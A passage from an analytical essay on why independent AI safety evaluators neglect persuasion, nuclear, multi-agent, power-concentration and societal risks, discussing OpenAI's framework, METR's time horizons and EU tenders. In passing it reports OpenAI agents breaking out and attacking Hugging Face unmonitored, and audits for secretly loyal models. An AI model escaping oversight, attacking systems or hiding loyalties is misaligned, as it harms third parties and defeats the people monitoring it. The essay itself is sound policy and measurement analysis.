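| Net new | An outcome that the same people couldn't achieve at that scale or cost without frontier AI, for example with the tools of 2021 |
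| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel immediately, or that nobody has a feasible way to repair |

These criteria don't rank risks by expected harm, because none of them accounts for how likely the harm is. A plausible catastrophe can qualify even if its yearly chance is one in a million, but a smaller harm that happens every year can't. For example, if a chatbot habit cost 20 million people $500 each a year, the total would be $10 billion. That is far above the $83 million at which an evaluator might break even, but below OpenAI's threshold for severe harm.

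The requirement that a risk be measurable is unrelated to the risk's size. OpenAI's announcement *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the three tracked categories (cybersecurity, AI self-improvement, and biological and chemical capabilities) as areas in which the company already had "mature evaluations". Capabilities that might cause severe harm but don't meet all five criteria for tracking can become "research categories", for which OpenAI promises to develop threat models and tests. OpenAI may therefore consider a capability dangerous and still leave it off the tracked list.

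OpenAI commits to independent evaluations only for tracked capabilities, and only if it thinks a release warrants deeper testing and a suitable evaluator is available. If OpenAI stops tracking a risk, outside evaluators lose this way of getting access to the model to test for it.

### OpenAI's decisions on persuasion and nuclear risk

In the first version of the framework, OpenAI tracked four categories: cybersecurity, CBRN threats, persuasion and model autonomy. In April 2025, it moved persuasion outside the framework and made nuclear and radiological risk a research category.

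OpenAI gave two kinds of reasons for the nuclear decision. The first is a version of the materials argument: an attacker needs fissile material, specialised equipment and considerable expertise, which suggests the risk is low. The second is that nobody can fully study the subject outside a classified setting, which suggests the risk is hard to measure. OpenAI expected nuclear risks to be much more severe than radiological ones, so it planned to research the nuclear risks first.

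OpenAI didn't even make persuasion a research category. It argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, such as standards that show where content came from. It also cited its investigations of misuse and its ban on using its products to manipulate political views. It concluded that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion", but didn't say which criterion they failed. The same sentence mentions its definition of severe harm, so severity was probably at least part of the reason.

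In *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported for Fortune that OpenAI would stop assessing models for persuasion before release. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that fights AI-manipulated content, told them this was a mistake because models were becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch of the Brookings Institution said OpenAI had ignored context, since persuasion may be far more dangerous to children or people in authoritarian states. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried about companies giving a risk lower priority just as their models came closer to posing it.

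An anonymous safety researcher from outside OpenAI told Goldman and Kahn that terms of service seemed a reasonable way to deal with malicious persuasion. He added that the risk is vaguer than a chemical attack and hard to evaluate before release. That is a defence of OpenAI's decision, but it doesn't show that the risk is low.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, accepted the nuclear decision because he considers biology by far the biggest of the four CBRN threats, but he rejected the decision on persuasion. The only technical explanation he could find for it was the last criterion, which lets OpenAI leave out a harm that is neither immediate nor irreversible. He acknowledged that there is less need to prepare for a harm that people can notice and repair. But people who have been persuaded may not want to repair anything. In the extreme case, a model that can convince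 almost anyone of anything could convince them that it isn't dangerous.

Later evidence partly supports both sides. In the 2026 persuasion trials, most of the AI's effect on attitudes faded within months, so ordinary persuasion does seem to wear off, but its consequences may last. Suppose 10% of voters talk to a persuasive chatbot in the last week of a campaign, and 2% of them switch from one candidate to the other. This changes 0.2% of all votes and moves the margin by 0.4 percentage points. That would change the result only in a very close election, but the result would stand even after the voters' opinions drifted back.

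OpenAI has not publicly reversed either decision. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), the company said on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building. Two weeks later, OpenAI still linked to the April 2025 version in *Path to Astra*, where it classified Astra as Critical for cybersecurity. The list of posts on OpenAI's *Safety* page included no new framework between 7 October and 9 November 2026.

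OpenAI does treat both risks as serious in a second document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with Californian and European rules. The systemic risks listed there include harmful manipulation and all four CBRN threats. The document also sets a much lower threshold for severe harm, which includes a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in losses. If "hundreds of billions" in the other framework means at least $200 billion, the two financial thresholds differ by a factor of 200, so a risk can easily meet the lower one without meeting the higher one.

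OpenAI has no scale for measuring manipulation, though it defines three levels of capability for each of cyber offence, CBRN and loss of control. The upper two CBRN levels describe only chemical and biological threats. OpenAI says it estimates the severity and probability of harm in those three areas but is still in the early stages of working out how to assess manipulation. It believes monitoring after release may suit manipulation better than testing before release. So OpenAI doesn't claim to have estimated the risk of manipulation and found it low.

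### How other developers choose

Google DeepMind (2025) says it designed its safety framework to address risks "in proportion to their severity", which comes close to stating the first premise as a policy. Its framework includes harmful manipulation, while OpenAI's excludes it. Both companies build general-purpose chatbots and can read the same research on persuasion. If expected harm alone determined what they tested, at least one of them would have to be badly mistaken about how much harm manipulation is likely to cause. More likely, they also disagree about what a safety framework is for.

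Few other developers explain their choices well enough for anyone to check them. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The team works at SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses how AI companies manage risk. They found that nine of the twelve companies monitor two to four risk domains, and most don't explain why they chose some risks over others. None publishes probability or severity scores for the risks it has identified.

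Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 (an Emirati technology company whose framework SaferAI helped write) scored above 10% for explaining what they left out. Stelling and colleagues criticise OpenAI for publishing criteria without saying why the excluded categories don't meet them. Their criticism is fair for persuasion but a little harsh for nuclear risk, where OpenAI gave reasons but didn't match them to its criteria.

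They also found that no company commits to a process for discovering new kinds of risk, with all twelve scoring 10% or less. Mowshowitz had noticed a step backwards in OpenAI's framework, whose first version treated "unknown unknowns" as a threat in their own right and whose second did not. A company that only tests for risks already on its list can't know whether an unlisted risk carries the greatest expected harm.

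The review covers what companies publish, so it can't establish that they have no estimates. OpenAI evidently has some. Stelling and colleagues also assessed Anthropic's May 2025 framework, which the company replaced in February 2026. Their findings show that outsiders can't check whether developers test most where expected harm is greatest, not that developers fail to do so.

### What independent experts think

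Experts with no product to release could in principle supply the missing estimates. In late 2025, the MIT AI Risk Initiative surveyed 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk. It used the Delphi method, in which panel members answer the same questions anonymously over several rounds, so they can revise their answers without deferring to the most famous members. The experts judged how severe and how likely each risk was, and rated how vulnerable different sectors of the economy were to it, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely).

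*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compares the vulnerability ratings with 684 US federal documents on AI, proposed and adopted, from January 2020 to January 2026. The documents rarely discuss interactions between AI agents or the devaluation of human effort, and seldom in detail when they do. But the experts typically rated sectors above 2.5 for vulnerability across the 24 risks, so they don't seem to have considered most of the neglected risks trivial.

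This is only modest support for taking those risks seriously. Vulnerability describes how badly a sector would cope with a risk, and a hospital can be very vulnerable to something that almost never happens. People who are unsure also tend to choose the middle of a scale. Hung and colleagues use only the vulnerability ratings, so their paper doesn't show how the experts ranked the five domains by severity or likelihood. Searches found no figures for either elsewhere.

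The comparison offers a rough test of whether official attention follows expert concern. The experts rated finance and healthcare as highly vulnerable, but federal documents on AI discuss them less than public administration or national security. Hung and colleagues warn that this doesn't prove neglect, because general laws already regulate banks and hospitals, and the study's sample excludes those laws. Writing policy documents is also different from testing models. Still, if legislators and officials don't reliably focus on the areas that worry experts, it is risky to assume that evaluators and developers do.

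### Why a lack of findings proves little

Few people have looked for danger in these domains, so a lack of alarming results doesn't show that the risk is low. If people decide not to test a domain because its risk seems low, they can't then cite the lack of such results as evidence that they were right.

Bayes' rule shows how much a lack of findings should count. If no test has found a danger, the chance that one exists is

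R = q(1 − d)ⁿ / (q(1 − d)ⁿ + 1 − q)

where

- R is the chance that the domain is dangerous, given that no test has found anything
- q is the chance that one would have given before any testing
- d is the chance that a single test detects the danger if it exists
- n is the number of tests

Suppose the chance of danger is 10%, and a test has a 30% chance of detecting the danger if it exists. One test that finds nothing lowers the chance of danger to 7.2%, and five lower it to 1.8%. With no tests, it stays at 10% no matter how many years pass. These figures assume that tests never raise false alarms and that each has an independent chance of detecting the danger. Repeating a test with the same blind spot adds much less. If the chance of detection is close to zero, as it was for some of the audits of secretly loyal models, even a long series of clean results provides almost no evidence of safety.

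Cohere, a Canadian developer, makes this mistake in its framework. Stelling and colleagues report that the framework excludes nuclear and radiological risks, along with AI systems that copy themselves, because studies of how likely such harms are use immature methods and often lack clear threat models. Cohere reasonably wants better evidence, since a company can't prepare for every conjecture, but if every developer waited for mature studies before testing, little would help those studies mature. OpenAI's criteria can have a similar effect, since a risk has to be measurable before OpenAI will routinely measure it. OpenAI's research categories are meant to prevent this, but they don't include persuasion.

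The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows the danger of such reasoning. OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model that broke out because it had underestimated what the model could do, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, whom Constantin quotes. Without monitoring, OpenAI had less chance of learning that its estimate was wrong. Its precautions did follow its estimate of the risk, but it corrected that estimate only after the attack on another company. It then made monitoring compulsory for reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on its most capable models, even though the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power required.

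Some harms, such as a break-in at another company or a terrorist nuclear explosion, would be hard to miss even without a test. If no such harm has been seen, that is evidence that the risk is low. This reasoning doesn't apply to a secretly loyal model or a slow change in what people believe, because either could go unnoticed for years.

A lack of tests doesn't show that a domain is either dangerous or safe. The risk has to be estimated from other evidence, such as physical barriers, past cases and what models can already do.

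### Where the low-risk explanation fits

On that evidence, low risk best explains the absence in the nuclear domain, at least for attacks by small groups. In the earlier illustration, a model tripled such a group's chance of success, which raised expected damage by $40 million a year. The evaluator in the worked example would avert $2.4 million of this, about half of its cost. So even if AI makes nuclear terrorism considerably more likely, there is reason to doubt that a private evaluator is worth paying for. But the margin is thin. If a group's yearly chance of getting the material were 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the evaluator would avert $24 million, more than its cost. The explanation also doesn't cover AI help for state weapons programmes, which can make their own material.

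Radiological attacks are easier to carry out but much less destructive. The Goiânia accident killed four people, far fewer than the lower of OpenAI's two thresholds. The cost of cleaning up after a dirty bomb in the centre of a large city might still exceed the financial threshold.

Low risk could explain why persuasion lacks a specialist independent evaluator, but this is unproven. The effects of single conversations are modest and fade, which supports the explanation. Nobody has measured the effects of years of daily use, and OpenAI's documents contain no estimate of the risk.

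Low risk is a poor explanation for the neglect of societal harms, because some of them may have already begun. The payroll data on young workers and the lawsuits over chatbots and suicide don't establish how much AI is to blame, but they make it hard to call the chance of harm remote. Most of these harms would fail OpenAI's last criterion because they develop slowly and people might still repair them. This suggests there will be time to respond, but the harms could still be large, and people could use that time only if somebody were measuring them.

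Whether concentration of power counts as a severe risk depends on how harm is defined. OpenAI counts deaths, grave injuries and economic damage, so a bloodless coup that ended elections in a rich country might not qualify. A coup that needed the cooperation of a few dozen people instead of many thousands would be new under OpenAI's fourth criterion, though a developer could argue that people carried out coups long before 2021. Such a coup could also be extremely hard to reverse. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how likely it is, so calling the risk low is a guess.

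The explanation is weakest for interacting agents, because OpenAI's agents worked together to attack Hugging Face in July 2026. The damage was far below OpenAI's threshold for severe harm, but the attack showed that the risk is more than theoretical. In his April 2025 review of the framework, Mowshowitz had objected that OpenAI considered only malicious users and misaligned models, while Google's account of AI safety also covered mistakes and dangers from multiple agents.

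## Does the absence reflect poor measurability?

OpenAI routinely tests only for risks it can already measure, and Cohere leaves out nuclear risk partly because the methods for studying it are immature. If nobody can measure a risk, an evaluator that specialises in it has nothing reliable to report. But a useful test needs several things, and a domain can have some of them without the others:

1. An agreed threat model. Testers and developers accept the same path to harm.
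2. Construct validity. The test captures the thing it is meant to capture.
3. A known right answer. The tester can tell whether a model's answer is correct or its attempt succeeded.
4. Results that carry over. A worse result in the test means more danger outside it.
5. A threshold. Somebody has said in advance which result calls for action.

Construct validity comes from psychology, where researchers needed it for traits that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) defines it as the degree to which a benchmark score is evidence for claims about the thing being tested. For example, a maths exam that forbids calculators uses convenient numbers, so a model that does well on it may still fail with large ones. The paper treats relevance to real settings as part of construct validity, but relevance is listed separately here because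 a test can accurately measure a skill that makes little difference in practice.

The scores below are judgements based on the work described so far, and some could reasonably be a step higher or lower.

| Domain | Agreed threat model | Construct validity | Known right answer | Carries over | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion and manipulation | Partly: the EU's Code names the risk, but signatories are still discussing scenarios | Partly: trials measure changed views, but the list of tactics omits false claims | Yes: a control group shows how far views moved | Partly: participants are paid, and most of the effect fades | Partly: Google DeepMind's framework covers it, but OpenAI has no scale |
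| Nuclear and radiological | Yes: a group obtains material, then builds a device | Partly: tests of weapons knowledge miss help with theft | Yes, but much of it is classified | Unknown: nobody can safely run a full trial | Partly: Anthropic had one in February 2026, but OpenAI's upper levels omit nuclear risk |
| Interacting agents | Partly: three kinds of failure, but many possible harms | Partly: agents in Microsoft's market don't learn from past sales | Partly: lost money is countable, but collusion can look like cooperation | Partly: testers can't try most combinations | None found |
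| Concentration of power | Partly: researchers describe several routes, but share no standard scenarios | Partly: PowerBench's requests involve no illegal means | Partly: auditors can plant a loyalty and look for it, but lawyers may disagree about legitimacy | No: insiders can use versions that outsiders never see | None found |
| Harms at the scale of society | Partly: clear for lost jobs, vague for lost influence | Partly: payrolls count jobs, but chats rarely reveal a user's true values | Partly: changes are countable, but their causes are disputed | No for tests before release | None found |

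Every domain at least partly meets some of the requirements. The one most often missing is a threshold, but people choose thresholds rather than discover them. For example, a developer could announce that it will add safeguards to any model that changes more minds than elite debaters do. The AI in the 2026 persuasion trials had already passed that threshold, so the main difficulty would be agreeing on how to respond.

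### What outsiders may not measure

Some of the low scores reflect restricted access to information rather than a lack of methods. Outsiders could repeat Anthropic's study of disempowered users if they had the conversation logs, and the US nuclear agency could publish its results if they weren't classified.

Evaluators sometimes see evidence that they aren't allowed to publish. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI speeds up the company's research, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). They concluded that, very roughly, AI development there was moving twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up, according to METR's *Independent Assessment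 of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR was free to disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence, but readers still can't check the conclusion for themselves.

The question was also hard to answer even with full access. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. Publishing everything would have let more people try, but might not have settled the question.

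One way to distinguish poor measurability from lack of access is to ask whether the developer's own staff, or officials with security clearance, could get the answer. They could find out how often a chatbot confirms users' delusions, or whether a model can reveal classified facts about weapons. But even with more access, they couldn't determine before release how ten years of chatbot use will affect a country's politics.

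### Specialists work with imperfect tests

Weak tests are common throughout AI. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% presented evidence of construct validity, and 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. These percentages are rough, because two experts reviewing the same paper agreed only moderately, and they describe academic benchmarks rather than the private tests of specialist evaluators. But if weak tests are this common, difficult measurement can't easily explain why these five domains in particular lack a specialist, because that explanation would lead us to expect clearly better tests in the domains that have one.

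Biology has a specialist independent evaluator, SecureBio, and AI models outperform experts on several biology benchmarks. It is less clear whether the models would help an untrained person in a laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested this with a randomised trial, the most direct way to measure uplift, in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). Between June and August 2025, they assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use only the ordinary internet, and the other could also use the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers. Over 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked alone on five tasks that simulate making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who graded their samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

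Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). So few people succeeded that we can learn very little from the comparison. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised success from 6.6% to about 12%.

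The researchers then pooled the results of all five tasks, in an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.4. The 95% interval was 0.74 to 2.62, which ranges from AI reducing the chance of success by about a quarter to more than doubling it. They estimated an 85.5% chance that AI helps at all.

Good benchmark scores did not translate into much success in the lab. Models often gave participants wrong genetic sequences and reagents, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices don't know what to ask or which answers to distrust, whereas experts write the benchmark questions in precise technical terms. The benchmarks they refer to include SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test. A trial comes closer to measuring the real harm than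 a benchmark does, but this one took eight weeks, and two new models came out before it ended. Its result is also a poor guide to late-2026 models.

METR's tests of autonomy have similar problems. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in time a skilled person needs, that the model completes half the time. METR times people on each task, runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve:

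log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

where

- p is the chance that the model completes the task
- t is the time a skilled person needs, in minutes
- α reflects how capable the model is
- β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer

When p is 50%, the left side is zero, so the horizon is 2^(α/β). If α is 7 and β is 1, the horizon is 2⁷ = 128 minutes. On tasks twice as long, the model's chance of success falls to 27%. The curve describes an average, and results on single tasks can be far from it. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

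In May 2026, METR added a warning to its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs enough tasks that the model often fails. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the suite take people eight hours or more.

Shorter horizons are uncertain too. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data. They report that METR has no valid measurement of human time for 29% of the tasks and uses an expert's figure instead. They also found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for models than tasks that take two minutes. Going from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both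 are tenfold increases. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) varied the assumptions about human times and found that the doubling time of the horizon changed by less than 10%, but that individual horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

A horizon measured on one kind of work is also a poor guide to another. METR (2026) reports that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compared projections from benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google published on their own staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the projected task length was 33 times OpenAI's figure of about 16 minutes and 41 times Google's figure of nine minutes. METR times people who are new to the material. An expert might be ten times faster,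 but the projections would still be three or four times the companies' figures. Naam's projections go beyond METR's measurements and he adjusted OpenAI's figure himself, so the exact ratios deserve little weight.

Biology and autonomy both have specialist evaluators, even though test results in both domains carry over to the real world poorly or uncertainly. Difficult measurement is therefore not enough to keep specialists away, though it may influence where they start. METR chose autonomy partly because testing it takes less specialised expertise than testing for biological weapons, according to a 2024 profile in Time. SecureBio's and METR's main tests also have clear right answers, which makes them easier to build and repeat. But persuasion trials have a clear outcome too, and no specialist has taken them up.

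### How METR built the time horizon

Measurement may improve once somebody pays people to work on it, and METR's history gives this idea some support. In 2022, METR was just its founder, Beth Barnes. It first tried to find out whether a model could earn money, buy computing power and spread copies of itself across the internet. By March 2024 it had 20 employees, and its policy director, Chris Painter, told Time that "the evals are not ready."

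A year later, METR's researchers introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They timed human experts on two larger sets of tasks and 66 new short ones. Nguyen and Fithian mention an older system that ties reading scores to a familiar outside scale, so the idea was not new. Much of METR's contribution was labour, since each task needed instructions, an automatic scorer and typically about four attempts by paid engineers.

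Models have repeatedly become too capable for the tasks. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and narrowed the margins of error for recent models. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), even the larger suite was by then nearly saturated, with few tasks left that the best models failed. In March, METR (2026) estimated that correcting errors in the human times might shorten the best models' horizons by about 30%, but couldn't rule out a reduction anywhere from 0% to 60%.

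On 20 November, METR published another update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It added much longer tasks and some that call for judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. METR used expert graders because this kind of task has no answer key, and testers of other risks could do the same.

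Because METR publishes its data, outsiders also improved the measure. Nguyen and Fithian built a statistical model that predicted success on held-out tasks better than METR's method did.

Other measures improved after they received funding. The Frontier Model Forum and the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio supported the trial by Hong and colleagues. The UK AI Security Institute followed its 2025 persuasion study with trials that added expert human persuaders and real donations.

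None of this proves that money can make any risk measurable. Donors may have backed METR because autonomy already looked measurable. METR has also struggled to hire enough researchers despite the money it has raised, according to remarks by Barnes reported in Business Standard. And four years of work have not produced a horizon that reliably predicts how a model performs in an ordinary office. But the history does show that a domain with no good measure can get a useful one within about three years, so the lack of one today is a weak reason not to start developing one.

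### Where no budget buys a test before release

A tester can stage a conversation, a software task or even a laboratory course, but not years of use by a whole society. Harms that take that long to develop, such as the gradual loss of human influence and most effects on jobs, cannot be validly tested before release, whatever the budget. The same is largely true of emotional dependence, although a tester can check a chatbot for features that might encourage it.

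Longer trials would not solve the problem, because models change too quickly. If the time horizon doubles every four months, the best models at the end of a year-long trial would have about eight times the horizon of the best ones at its start.

Money helps more in the other domains. In a persuasion trial, a bigger budget can pay for enough participants to tell whether a new model changes more minds in one conversation than the last model did, though the trial still can't show what years of use do to someone. For interacting agents, a bigger budget pays for more runs, though never enough to cover every combination.

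Hong and colleagues ran their trial without letting novices make a dangerous virus. They supplied the materials, used a stand-in virus and split the work into separate tasks. These choices limit what the trial reveals about a real attack, but it is still among the best evidence available. A nuclear experiment could similarly have novices plan a theft from an invented nuclear site instead of building a weapon.

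For concentration of power, better methods could show whether a model would help with a coup or has a hidden loyalty, as long as the auditor can examine the version that insiders use. No test can forecast whether a particular president or chief executive will attempt a coup, but biology evaluators test models even though they can't predict who will become a terrorist.

An evaluator could still track harms that appear only after a model's release. Its findings would come too late to prevent the first damage, which lowers L, the avertable loss in the earlier formula. But a developer could still change the model, and a government could respond.

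A test can also be worth its cost even if it misses most dangers. With the other numbers in the worked example unchanged, the $5 million evaluator breaks even if its tests detect 25% of dangers. If the avertable loss were ten times larger, detecting 2.5% would be enough. At that rate, though, a clean result would be almost no evidence of safety, and the evaluator would have to state this whenever it published one.

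## Does the absence reflect missing funders or missing clients?

A funder pays for an evaluator's capacity, such as salaries and computing power, without needing the result of any particular assessment. For example, a foundation might cover a laboratory's salaries for three years. A client pays for an assessment because a decision of theirs depends on it, as when a ministry orders a test of a chatbot before letting schools use it.

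A client usually brings access as well as money, because a developer can hand over its own model before release and a regulator may be able to demand it. In the earlier formula, a funder covers C, the evaluator's cost, and may raise d by paying for better tests. A client also raises a, the chance that somebody acts on a finding, because the client has a decision to make that the result can change.

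If a domain lacks only funders, a grant should be enough to create an evaluator whose findings change decisions. If it lacks clients, the same grant would fund reports on released models, and nobody would have to act on the findings.

Most evaluators have some of each.

| Evaluator | Funders | Clients |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Donors, with about $71 million in commitments over six months of 2026 | Developers, which provide access and free usage |
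| SecureBio | Coefficient Giving, through a multi-year grant | Several developers, the US CAISI and the European Commission |
| FAR.AI | Donors, including one grant of $500,000 for work on manipulation | The European Commission |
| Transluce | Donors, with a target of $11 million for one year | Paying customers, who supply about 20% of its funding |

METR's arrangement is unusual, because the developers act as clients in every respect except the fee.

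### Why nobody volunteers to pay

Assessments are hard to sell because a published one is a public good. Anyone can read it, including rival developers who paid nothing, and one person's reading leaves no less for the next. A buyer therefore pays the full cost and gets only part of the benefit. Such a buyer has a reason to pay only if

s × B > C

where

- s is the share of the benefit that the buyer receives
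- B is the total expected benefit per year
- C is the evaluator's yearly cost

In the earlier worked example, B is $6 million and C is $5 million, so s must be above 83%. A developer that would bear 10% of the averted loss gains only $0.6 million, and five such developers together gain $3 million, which is still less than C. The evaluator could sell its findings only to subscribers, but then it would not meet the criterion of publishing its assessments.

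A developer has more reason to pay for a test when someone requires it. Suppose a hospital chain won't buy a chatbot without an outside test, and the developer expects a $20 million profit from the sale. The developer will then pay $5 million for the test even if it would bear none of the harm from a faulty chatbot. Developers therefore tend to pay first for tests that customers, regulators or their own safety frameworks require. Under its framework, OpenAI offers outside evaluation only for the capabilities it tracks, which exclude persuasion and nuclear risk.

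Investors also seem to favor evaluations that businesses can use. Vals AI, a for-profit evaluator, measures how well models perform tasks in particular industries, and businesses can use the results to choose a product. It grew from eight employees to roughly 30 in 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round in August, according to CNBC (2026).

### METR's money and its search for staff

Evaluators of the best-known risks no longer seem to lack donors. On 14 August 2026, METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. It received $13.6 million in total contributions in 2024, according to the tax filing that CNBC cites.

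The increase is about fivefold, but it compares pledges that may cover several years with one year's contributions. For example, in October 2024 the Audacious Project, which gathers donations for large charitable projects, raised about $38 million for joint work by METR and the research organisation RAND. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) put METR's share at about $17 million. That is more than METR's total reported contributions for 2024, so some of the money must have counted towards other years.

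Even so, $71 million is a lot for an organisation of METR's size. If each employee cost $500,000 a year, it would pay for 50 people for almost three years.

METR has also kept its income separate from the companies it assesses. It refused a fee from OpenAI for investigating the Hugging Face attack, and it does not accept gifts from employees of frontier AI companies or gifts made at their direction. This policy probably excludes some wealthy donors who understand the work unusually well. METR names the Sijbrandij Foundation and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street among its supporters.

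Barnes complained of a talent shortage even though METR advertised salaries of up to $503,000, according to Business Standard. METR's staff grew from 20 in March 2024 to fewer than 50 in October 2026, much more slowly than its funding.

METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) is more positive. It describes hiring people from leading doctoral programmes and an experienced chief operating officer, and credits "strong interest from candidates". The two accounts could both be true if METR attracts enough good applicants to grow steadily, but not enough to spend money as fast as donors offer it.

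The staff shortage may be less severe in some of the five neglected domains. METR needs researchers whom AI developers also want to hire. An evaluator of persuasion needs psychologists and survey statisticians, and an evaluator of power concentration needs constitutional lawyers. Developers probably compete less for these people, although every evaluator would still need some engineers. Nuclear risk is harder to staff, because few people understand both nuclear security and frontier AI. It is too early to blame a lack of people for the gaps in persuasion and power concentration, because no funder seems to have offered enough money to test whether they could be hired.

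### Grants for the neglected domains

Of the five domains, manipulation received the clearest recent grants. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes five grants worth about $1.16 million in total. The charity, which directs donations from entrepreneurs, gave $500,000 to FAR.AI and $200,000 to Apart Research for tests of manipulation. Those two grants together equal about 1% of METR's $71 million.

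Both grants support work for the EU's AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. FAR.AI is developing tests for a group of organisations that works on manipulation for the Office, and Apart Research is running a six-month task force. Founders Pledge thought that the Office had a mandate to enforce standards on manipulation but lacked the capacity, and that the non-profits helping it needed money before its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. A funder was supplementing what a client had agreed to pay.

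FAR.AI's earlier work suggests that grant-funded research can sometimes influence a developer even when no client has ordered it, at least when the result is embarrassing and the fix is fairly simple. After FAR.AI showed that Gemini would argue for mass violence, Google built its own manipulation tests and reduced Gemini's compliance on those topics by over 50 percentage points. However, this account comes from Founders Pledge, which funds FAR.AI and reports the change as a success, and Google may have been planning some of the changes anyway.

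Money for the other domains is harder to find. In a funding appeal, Transluce planned to spend 15% of the money it hoped to raise on evaluating new models and on acute public concerns, including manipulation, mental health and child safety. Another 10% would start new projects, possibly on multi-agent failures. If Transluce met its $11 million target, these shares would be $1.65 million and $1.1 million, and each would cover several subjects.

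Founders Pledge also gave $63,000 to the EvalEval Coalition, which developed a common format for reporting test results. The format could help in any domain by making scores from different testers easier to compare. Searches found no grant from 2025 or 2026 for a standing evaluator of nuclear risk, interacting agents or concentration of power, but some donors don't publish their grants, so a few such grants may exist. A lack of funders therefore remains a plausible explanation in these three domains, but it is now only part of the explanation for manipulation.

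### The EU becomes a client

In 2025, the AI Office issued a €9,080,000 tender for help with several risks, divided into six lots, or separate contracts, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. The Office is fully a client, because the AI Act lets it evaluate a model and lets the Commission ask the developer to reduce the risk or restrict the model's availability.

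The EU tender comes close to an experiment on the missing-clients explanation. It simultaneously created a buyer for evaluations of manipulation and sociotechnical risk, neither of which had a private specialist, and for evaluations of risks that already had one. *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M* (SamuelK, 2025) lists the budget for each lot.

| Lot | Budget | Contractors found | Private specialist already working |
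|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk | €1.8 million | FAR.AI (leader), SecureBio, SaferAI and three subcontractors | SecureBio, for biology |
| Cyber offence | €2 million | None found | Irregular |
| Loss of control | €1.8 million | None found | METR, Apollo Research |
| Harmful manipulation | €1.2 million | FAR.AI as a subcontractor; leader not found | None found |
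| Sociotechnical risk | €1.2 million | Technopolis, TNO, Algorithm Audit, WIK-Consult, Spark and academics | None found |
| Software for testing AI agents | €1.08 million | None found | Not a risk domain |

These are budgets, and the winners may have agreed to different prices. By July 2025, the European Commission had raised the estimated total to €9.33 million, so at least one of the budgets had probably changed.

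Transluce describes itself as a contractor to the AI Office but doesn't say which lot, if any, it works on. Its March 2026 presentation to the Code's signatories would fit the manipulation lot, but doesn't establish that Transluce leads that lot or even belongs to it.

The European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, describes similar work for all five risk lots. Contractors hold workshops with the AI Office to produce threat models, specific scenarios and thresholds. They build new tests, fit existing public ones into the same framework, and write a standard procedure for assessing risk. The Office can also order more complex work, such as attacks on a model's safeguards or studies of uplift. The contracts could supply the thresholds that the neglected domains lack.

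The new tests will be private to the Commission. This keeps the questions out of training data, but a contractor may not be allowed to use the tests for anyone else or publish the results. If so, the contractor could work on manipulation for three years without building the public record that a specialist evaluator needs.
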